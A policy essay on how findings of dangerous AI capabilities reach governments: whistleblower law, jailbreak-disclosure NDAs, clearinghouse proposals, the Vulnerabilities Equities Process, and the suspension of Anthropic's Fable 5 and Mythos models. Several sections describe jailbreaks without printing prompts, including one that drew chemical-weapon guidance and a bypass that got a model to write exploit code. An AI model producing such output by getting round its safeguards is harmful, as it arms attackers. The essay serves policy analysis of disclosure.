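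### What employees may report

An employee who knows about a finding can report it to the authorities if the company won't. California protects "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, or use a contract to stop them.

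This protection is wider than the company's own duty to report, because it applies even if the danger hasn't caused an incident. Even if OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach, a safety employee who reasonably believed the tests posed such a danger could have told the attorney general. An employee who discovered that a model was dangerously good at teaching weapons work could do the same.

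If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence.

The protections have gaps in who is covered and whom they can tell. An engineer on another team who comes across a danger by chance isn't a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still applies, but it mainly helps people who report violations of the law, and a dangerous model may not violate any. The list of recipients for protected reports omits journalists, the public and even the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, so a cautious employee would write to the attorney general.

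Large developers in California must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, and every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. These requirements are in the text of California's SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, presents them as an improvement Illinois made on California's law. Illinois employees will also be able to use a state hotline. New York's law is stricter than California's about deadlines, but it has no whistleblower provisions, according to the same summary.

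### What outside evaluators and researchers may report

Contracted evaluators see much of what a developer's employees see but don't have the same protection. SB 53 stops companies from silencing covered employees, but an outside firm's staff are not the developer's employees. They also depend on the developer for access and often for payment. The evaluators' contract therefore largely determines whether they can tell the government about a finding, so it matters that they negotiate the right to report before they start work.

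From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow the law's rules on safety frameworks and publications. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid it to copy them or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send that version to the state agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact the report even if officials ask to see it. The audit checks compliance rather than what the models can do, and if an auditor did notice a dangerous capability, officials might never see the passage describing it.

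Independent researchers are freer, at least until they sign an agreement that restricts them. Anyone can use California's reporting system, but the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review anyone else's. The system is also for critical safety incidents, so it doesn't suit the two researchers' tutoring trial or their way around the model's refusals. They could write to any official, but the system gives them no reason to expect an answer.

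Researchers can instead tell the developer, but the developer may require them to keep the finding secret. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) examines what happens to people who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's bars participants from discussing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed them.

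These agreements have no stated exception for governments. A researcher who joins one of the programmes and discovers that a model gives useful advice on nerve agents may therefore be unable to tell the officials responsible for chemical weapons, or to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Companies have a good reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak from the public, but that doesn't justify keeping it from a government's weapons experts or requiring silence after a fix.

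Researchers who refuse to sign may have no suitable way to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give users no way to explain how a jailbreak works. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and received only an automated reply. The email included screenshots of the model's answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon.

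We can't tell from one unanswered email how the company usually treats such reports, or whether somebody read this one and quietly fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a record that they knew about a danger could help people sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it was the reason here. Both also work in the field they want companies to open up, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Even so, the case illustrates a weakness in private reporting, because the finder couldn't tell whether the report had reached anyone and so had little basis for deciding whether to wait, try a government office, or publish.

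A researcher may also have legal worries, because trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. If the answers contain nuclear secrets, receiving or sharing them might even break US secrecy laws, and it is not obvious how a researcher could describe the problem to an official without breaking those laws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but to let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Researchers could also describe their work publicly in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic already runs a similar programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the programme after the US government reportedly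 suspended access to its Fable 5 model over such a jailbreak. The programme suggests that a company can receive dangerous reports without imposing permanent silence. Letting researchers tell governments would create a few more copies of each jailbreak and slightly raise the risk of leaks, but that seems worth accepting so that officials know what the models can be made to do.

### Two designs for a reporting system

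Two proposals from 2024 try to replace this patchwork. The US clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities, which its designers call coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, would accept reports from anyone. It borrows its basic idea from computer security, where a coordinator often passes news of a flaw to those who can fix it before the public hears. It would work like this:

1. A finder sends evidence of a dangerous capability to the model's developer and to a coordinator, preferably a government office that can offer legal protection to people who report.
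2. The coordinator's staff check what kind of danger it is, judge how serious it seems, and discard reports that don't need action.
3. They send the rest to the federal agency that leads on that danger. A report about hacking, for instance, would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
4. The lead agency verifies the capability and brings together others who can respond. If the danger is severe, it alerts the National Security Council.
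5. The agencies, the developer and any relevant businesses prepare defences, ideally before the capability becomes public knowledge.

The designers illustrate this with an invented case. A company notices, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator and tightens its own security, and federal agencies then use the model to find and repair the flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. The case shows who would do what, but everything in it goes right, and the defenders get a year's head start.

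The coordinator would be cheap to run. Its designers estimate that it would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. Deciding which department should house it would be harder, and the designers consider parts of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy without choosing one. Some dangers, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers, don't belong to any existing agency, so the coordinator would have to track those itself.

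Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, focus on what developers should report and who should see it. They propose that developers divide their information into three parts. Details of how a developer trains and uses its models would go only to the government, because competitors could exploit them. Information about risks, including test results, dangerous capabilities and near misses, would go to the government, other participating developers and selected independent experts. The same recipients would get a description of the developer's safeguards.

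The government and the developers would then decide how to respond, with advice from the experts. Developers would receive other companies' safety information only if they shared their own, which would give them a reason to join. The government could also divide the material among its agencies, sending the biological findings to biosecurity officials and the rest to cybersecurity officials.

In a voluntary system, developers could stay anonymous to one another but not to the government. They might also pay a deposit that they would get back gradually as they cooperated. If a law made reporting compulsory, Kolt and colleagues would add penalties for false reports, money for the agencies, and some protection from lawsuits arising from what a company reports. That protection would address one of the developers' main objections, but if drafted carelessly, it could make it harder for people harmed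 by a model to get compensation. The proposal doesn't settle whether developers should report a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model crosses some threshold of danger.

The two researchers would do better under the clearinghouse, which would accept their report. Kolt and colleagues' system might consult them as experts, but it takes its reports from developers. It would, however, collect information about near misses and plans for future models, which outsiders rarely have. A government could combine the two systems by having developers report regularly and letting the coordinator also accept reports from everyone else.

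Both proposals built on a federal rule that no longer exists. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training activities, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order relied on a power the government had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry. The clearinghouse's designers warned that this power might not support a permanent reporting system and asked Congress to pass a law instead. Congress had not done so when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

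California, New York and Illinois kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but changed what a developer must report promptly. The order required developers to report a safety test that revealed a dangerous capability. The same result can wait for the next periodic summary under the state laws, unless the model has already caused serious harm or deceived its developer. A federal coordinator set up today would therefore have to persuade companies to send their test results voluntarily, or ask three state offices for whatever they are allowed to share.

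## What do officials do with a finding once they have it?

After a finder tells the government about a danger, officials make most of the decisions, and the finder may never learn what they decided. Officials can file the report, study it, warn the people at risk, restrict the technology, classify the information, or keep it for the state's own use. They can also combine these responses, for instance by classifying the details of a flaw and sending power companies a general warning.

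| Response | For the finder | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| File it | Silence, which looks the same as slow work | No protection |
| Study it | Requests for data and help, and less control over who has the details | Protection later, if the study leads to action |
| Warn those at risk | The result most finders want, though perhaps without credit | Protection for whoever gets the warning and can act on it |
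| Restrict the technology | A developer may lose sales, and an outside researcher may lose access | Fewer people can misuse the technology or use it for defence |
| Classify it | Possible limits on discussing it, and little news of what officials did | No way to judge the danger or the response |
| Keep it for the state's use | Unintended help to spies or soldiers | Continued exposure to anyone else who discovers the same thing |

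Governments have many reasons to file away a report about a threat that isn't urgent. Studying the report can be risky, because officials need the details to do it. If Ekins had given the White House the VX data it asked for, he would have had no control over who used it afterwards.

The worst outcome for someone who reported a danger to get it fixed is that officials keep the finding for the state's own use, because they then benefit from leaving the danger unfixed. American agencies have to decide whether to keep or disclose software flaws often enough that they have a written procedure for it.

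### Keeping software flaws secret

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An agency that discovers one can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into the computers of criminals and foreign governments. American agencies make this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. (An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome.)

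The government set up the VEP in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that many websites use for encryption. Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the VEP as evidence that the government leaned towards disclosure. But Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, using an internal process.

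The first Trump administration published a new charter, The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) links the decision to growing concern about secret stockpiles, after the government lost control of hacking tools that others then used in large attacks. Under the charter, agencies must disclose a flaw unless they have "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

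Zero Day describes how the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The agency that discovers the flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five business days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, a review board votes. If the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If it votes to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the flaw again a year later, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting it.

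EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017) lists the NSA, CIA, FBI, Commerce Department and Department of Homeland Security among the review board's members. The NSA also runs the secretariat, so an agency whose work includes breaking into computers administers the process for deciding which flaws to disclose.

The charter sorts the criteria into four groups. Under defence, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to discover the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether the maker can fix it. Under intelligence and law enforcement, it considers how useful the flaw is to the government and whether other methods would work. The last two groups cover the harm to relations with industry and with other countries if people learned that the government had known. Instead of fully disclosing the flaw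 or keeping it secret, the board can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use it, or inform allies in secret.

In fiscal year 2023, agencies disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were new, and ten were flaws the board had previously decided to keep secret. The office couldn't say how many of the 39 had been fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. It also didn't publish how many flaws the agencies kept secret.

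Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that held in 2023, the 29 new disclosures would mean that agencies reviewed about 32 new flaws and kept at most three. But they also disclosed ten flaws that year that they had previously kept, so they must have kept more than three a year at some point or built up a store over several years. The percentage also leaves out flaws that never go through the review, which agencies can skip when they buy a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or when a foreign government shares one on similar terms.

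Critics object that nobody outside government sits on the board. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge how dangerous a flaw is, because they don't know who has built the faulty code into medical devices or banking machines. She doubts that officials can do better. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), one critic said that any administration could rewrite the rules "with the stroke of a pen". Congress has since required reports to its intelligence committees, but it hasn't put the rest of the process into law.

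The best argument for keeping software flaws secret is that spies need some way into an adversary's computers, and a flaw nobody else knows about does the public little harm. A 2017 RAND study gives this some support. It examined one set of flaws that a seller had made available to the government, and they generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or the maker removed them by accident. But the study was done before AI models could search for flaws on a large scale. If a rival's model can find the same flaw next month, the public runs a much bigger risk while an agency keeps it secret.

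The charter covers flaws in information systems, so it has no instructions for officials on handling a model that helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. The two researchers who found such a model couldn't count on even this weak presumption that officials will warn somebody.

### Anthropic gives Mythos to defenders

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*. In the week before the model's launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of Anthropic, four other technology companies and two security firms, and discussed what to do if AI gave attackers the advantage.

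On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which limited the model to organisations that defend important software. SiliconANGLE (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and the company was extending the project to about 150 more. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws had been fixed.

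Anthropic kept talking to officials, briefing federal agencies' chief information officers on May 7 and 8 and members of the House Homeland Security Committee later that month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

The NSA reportedly had access to Mythos from early on. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, citing officials who spoke to Bloomberg, describes the agency using the model to look for holes in Microsoft's software. The officials didn't say what it had found. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* cites a later Financial Times report that the agency was also exploring offensive uses. It is unclear whether anyone has used Mythos in a live operation. If these reports are right, the VEP board may have had many more flaws to consider.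 Microsoft also had the model and could look for the same flaws, which gives the government less reason to keep them secret.

On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, had told him this. The NSA declined to comment on the claim.

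An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder version, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure systems together with Anthropic, and it identified some vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this doesn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Warner may have conflated finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them in a brief remark. The milder version is safer to rely on, and it would still give officials a good reason to worry about who else could use the model.

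### The order of June 12

By the time Warner spoke, Anthropic had released two newer models. Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. A week earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had already let American and British officials test Fable's safeguards. One person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the US government had approved the release, but no official has confirmed this.

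Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing partner, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the finding, according to Sy and Hudgins of PBS NewsHour. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

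Allied governments had no warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards, also lost access.

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Freifeld, who saw the letter, reports that Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere using the models. An unnamed official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said publicly that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and described the bypass as a way to get a working cyber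 weapon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this version alongside the company's.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the bypass was narrow and exposed minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that developers could hardly release anything if governments recalled every model with a weakness like that. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law.

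More than 100 cybersecurity specialists backed Anthropic in an open letter. They said the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also thought it was dangerous to take such tools away from defenders.

Anthropic has better evidence than the government about what the bypass did. It later tested weaker models on the same task, and every one could reproduce the exploit that Fable had written. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can try them. The government hasn't published any evidence. But officials might have worried that a small hole in Fable's safeguards suggested somebody would find a larger one. If Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems within hours, keeping it from foreign users while the government fixed them would make some sense. The claim about Mythos comes from one anonymous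 official, and the public can't check how much it mattered.

Anthropic had already refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. This makes the officials' unpublished evidence harder to take on trust, though it doesn't prove they acted out of spite.

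The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored access the next day, while still negotiating over other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant the new filter, the promises or something else.

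Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave a little more detail at a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If both statements are accurate, either the testers were more worried than Anthropic suggests or other officials gave their view little weight.

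Kessler also said that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order, because letters of this kind don't require it. The shutdown affected hundreds of millions of people, but it didn't need the review by several agencies that normally takes place before the government decides to keep a single software flaw secret.

Officials acted within hours of Amazon's private warning, so they can move very fast when they think a danger is urgent. But other companies may conclude that they could lose a product if they, or a business partner, honestly report a weakness in their model.

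### Publishing test results or keeping the rules secret

Governments also have to decide how much to tell the public about their own tests of AI models. In June, IBTimes UK reported that the government's testing body had been told to stop publishing its reports. After the June order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the supposedly voluntary framework had become a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

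There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Developers who know exactly what officials will test can train a model to pass without making it safer. A list of the capabilities that worry American officials might give a hostile state ideas. The June executive order provides for classified benchmarks, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, so some tests may draw on secret intelligence. Companies may also share more if they know the results will stay private.

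These are reasons to keep a test's questions and some of the answers secret. They are much weaker reasons to hide which models need testing, what counts as failing, who decides and how a company can appeal, because publishing those rules wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. If the rules are secret, developers can't predict whether a finding will lead to a quiet request or a letter like Lutnick's, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

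Britain's AI Security Institute publishes results from its tests, such as a December 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Publishing can help people outside government prepare. For example, if tests show that new models are much better at hacking, a company can strengthen its network before attackers get similar tools.

Publishing a test also lets other experts look for mistakes in it and lets outsiders check a developer's claims against a government's results. In the June dispute, the public had only Anthropic's account of what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable's safeguards.

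Attackers can also read the results and may learn which models are worth trying to misuse. Developers might stop cooperating with a tester that embarrasses them, and the institute depends on access that others can withdraw, as it learned in June.

The two governments keep partly different things secret, so neither would have to choose one policy for everything. A government could publish its rules and headline results (the British publish the results) and still keep the test questions and the most dangerous answers secret. That seems better than silence about the whole system, particularly for slow-moving threats, where businesses have time to act on a warning.

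### A permanent channel for secret findings

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks the June dispute went badly because government and industry were making up the rules as they went. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she says the government's "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" use of its powers has left little trust between the two sides. She expects the next dispute to be about biology, where there are few real attacks to learn from and much of what governments know about attackers is secret.

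The proposed remedy is an AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent body where companies and intelligence agencies would exchange secret information. Companies would report what their models can do, which requests look dangerous and who seems to be making them, but would not hand over identifiable user records or trade secrets. In return, agencies would explain how real attackers work, so that companies could test for realistic threats. The centre would also run classified tests of new models and judge whether publishing a finding would be dangerous.

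Export-control law can make it risky for a company even to describe a weapons-related finding to the wrong person, so staying silent may be legally safer. Hersman wants rules that protect companies from liability when they report in good faith. To encourage companies to report, the centre would have a firewall preventing anyone from using their reports for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". Companies would help govern the centre, and it would not collect foreign intelligence. Few company employees would get full access, because security clearances take a long time and go only to US citizens, so the centre would write less secret versions of its reports for everyone else.

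The firewall is the most attractive part of the plan for companies and the hardest to make work. Suppose Amazon had taken its finding about Fable to the centre. If officials could still have used the report to stop foreign access, Anthropic would have had as much to fear as before. If they couldn't, the government would have promised not to act on the kind of report it most needs. One option would be to allow temporary restrictions but require officials to show the developer their evidence and have another agency review it within days. Hersman doesn't discuss this, though the proposal includes agreed procedures and practice exercises before a crisis.

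The centre would also mainly serve large companies and people with clearances, so the two university researchers would have no obvious place in it. Hersman would have it send out warnings in a crisis, but doesn't say who would decide whether to warn hospitals, laboratories or the public about a danger that might be years away. The proposal has no equivalent of the VEP's presumption in favour of disclosure, and the NSA and CIA would supply much of the centre's expertise.

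## Why may a government leave a serious but non-urgent threat alone?

American officials acted on Amazon's warning about Fable within hours because they thought the danger was urgent. Officials seldom act that quickly on a danger that may be ten years away, even when they believe it is real. Some are careless, but much of the delay would occur even if all of them were capable and hard-working. They receive more warnings than they can read, and in most months something else matters more.

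### More information than attention

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon argued that plentiful information makes attention scarce, much as plentiful rabbits make lettuce scarce, because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. In his essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, he adds that most of the burden falls on the recipients. If someone sends a sixty-page report to twenty officials, for example, each official needs an afternoon to read it.

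Simon concluded that a new office reduces the workload of the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it sends out. The proposed clearinghouse for dangerous AI capabilities might receive up to 1,000 reports a year. By Simon's test, it would help senior officials if its staff discarded most of the reports and cut the rest to a page each, but it would add to their workload if it forwarded everything.

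*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) builds a theory of government on Simon's idea. They argue that policymakers rarely lack information, because interest groups, agencies, think tanks and academics constantly supply it. The harder task is choosing which problems to work on, which comes before comparing solutions. People can think about only a few things at once, and their emotions largely decide which. A government can do better than one person because its agencies work on many problems at the same time. But large changes usually need the president, Congress or the courts, which can take up only a few problems at a time. While they deal with one problem, such as taxes, others, such as public health, may get worse.

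On this theory, no fixed level of seriousness makes a government act. Evidence that would lead to a new law in a quiet year may lead to nothing in a year crowded with other issues. Jones and Baumgartner also expect governments to overreact after a long delay, because pressure builds up while nobody is paying attention. They use decades of records on American hearings, laws, budgets and news coverage to support the general pattern of long periods of little change interrupted by sudden bursts.

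Officials and voters also rarely compare one problem with another. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after September 11, 2001 than in the attacks, yet most people would be appalled by a proposal to move money from counterterrorism to road safety. Such comparisons can mislead, since terrorists might have gone on to do far worse. But without them, an official has no way to notice that a neglected threat is larger than the one in the news.

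Jones and Baumgartner are still fairly optimistic, because they think democracies eventually correct many of their mistakes. They suggest judging a political system more by the errors it corrects than by those it makes. This is reassuring about tax policy, but much less so about a mirror bacterium or an engineered pandemic, where the first mistake might be too large to correct.

### A problem, a solution and the right moment

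Governments may not act on a problem even when it gets attention. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this with three "streams" that usually run separately: people notice problems, specialists work on solutions (sometimes for years before anyone wants them), and elections or changes in the public mood alter what politicians are willing to do. Governments act when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window.

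California's levees are a good example. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) recounts that in January 2005 experts described the flood risk in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". The solution was known to be strengthening the levees, but large-scale work had to wait until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Katrina revealed nothing new about California's levees, but it changed the politics. The next year 64% of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly affect.

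Someone who brings officials a problem without a solution may therefore waste a chance for policy action. The VX article may have wasted such a chance, because it reached the White House during a war but contained no specific request.

Policy windows also close. The economist Anthony Downs described how this happens in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces in part. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel sure that somebody can fix it. They gradually learn what they would have to give up to fix it, become discouraged or bored, and move on to a newer problem. The old problem remains and occasionally regains attention. Downs thought conditions were usually worst in the first stage, before the public had noticed the problem.

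New Orleans itself seems to have followed this course. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The fall is smaller than it looks, because the first survey let people choose two priorities and the second counted only one. Some residents may also have noticed that repairs were under way. But it is hard to believe that hurricanes had become a minor worry for a city below sea level.

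Downs was writing about American problems such as poverty, in which a minority already suffers from arrangements that benefit many other people. His account fits AI only partly. Many people benefit from AI products and would dislike losing them, but a future catastrophe has no victims yet for television crews to film. The risk of one may therefore stay in the first stage longer than the problems he described.

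Public attention can have lasting effects because agencies created during an alarm often survive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's theory on US federal organisations and found that the government tended to create and replace them most often when public concern peaked or immediately afterwards. This is only a correlation, and a new agency can itself draw attention to a problem. But it suggests that the year after a scare is a good time to set up an office for slower threats.

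### Why true warnings look like false ones

In 1941 the United States could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves, but the attack on Pearl Harbor still surprised it. The historian Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, blamed an excess of information. The clues that pointed to Hawaii ("signals") arrived among many more that pointed elsewhere ("noise"). Historians find the signals easily because they know what happened next.

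The warnings that did reach Hawaii were also vague, and a vague warning lets each reader prepare for whatever they already fear. In late November, Washington told the Army's commander there that hostile action was possible at any moment. He prepared for sabotage by local residents and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made the planes easier to bomb.

Careful finders can't avoid vagueness altogether. If the two researchers described their small trial honestly, they would say that the model might help some beginners do some kinds of harm. A busy official can just as easily conclude that it might not. If the researchers remove the qualifications, the official is more likely to act but, if no harm follows, less likely to believe their next report.

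The official might also fail to recognise the finding as a warning. Jones and Baumgartner stress that information is often ambiguous as well as uncertain, because people can agree on a fact but interpret it differently. In the 1950s American policymakers saw nuclear power mainly as progress, and only later gave much weight to its dangers. An official responsible for education or industry could read that a model teaches beginners laboratory work remarkably well and think it was good news.

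Some of the delay occurs before a warning reaches anyone with power. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and must choose between alerting a senior decision maker now and waiting to learn more. Waiting helps the analyst avoid a false alarm but uses up time the decision maker might need. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same difficulty in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He wrote that people find it hard to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and that by then it is usually too late.

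Clearer warnings would solve only part of this problem. In *Crisis and Intelligence*, Kitchens cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who argued in 1978 that the people who receive the analysis usually make the worst mistakes in intelligence failures, since leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Betts also doubted the usual remedies. Leaders have no time to hear every side of every question, and if someone's job is to disagree with everything, colleagues learn to ignore them. Preparing for the worst case every time would be ruinously expensive.

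Scholars call the failure of a warning to produce action the warning-response gap, or the warning-response problem, as in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010). The term is useful because it separates this failure from the failure to receive a warning at all, and people often confuse the two. A government that never received a warning needs better channels, but one that received it and did nothing may already have good ones.

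### What voters reward

Politicians who prepare for a disaster may get no credit. Healy and Malhotra studied five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county, along with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. They separated relief, which helps after a disaster, from preparedness, which includes flood defences and planning for earthquakes. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national trends, so the results don't simply reflect that some places are always prone to floods or always vote Republican.

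Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 a person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, and an extra vote cost about $27,000 on average. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal spending fit these incentives, whether or not politicians were aware of them. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

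Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage over a four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. Both estimates are rough. The margin of error on the first runs from roughly $1.60 to $13, though even $1.60 would repay the money before the next election. If the government had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next dollar would have prevented less damage.

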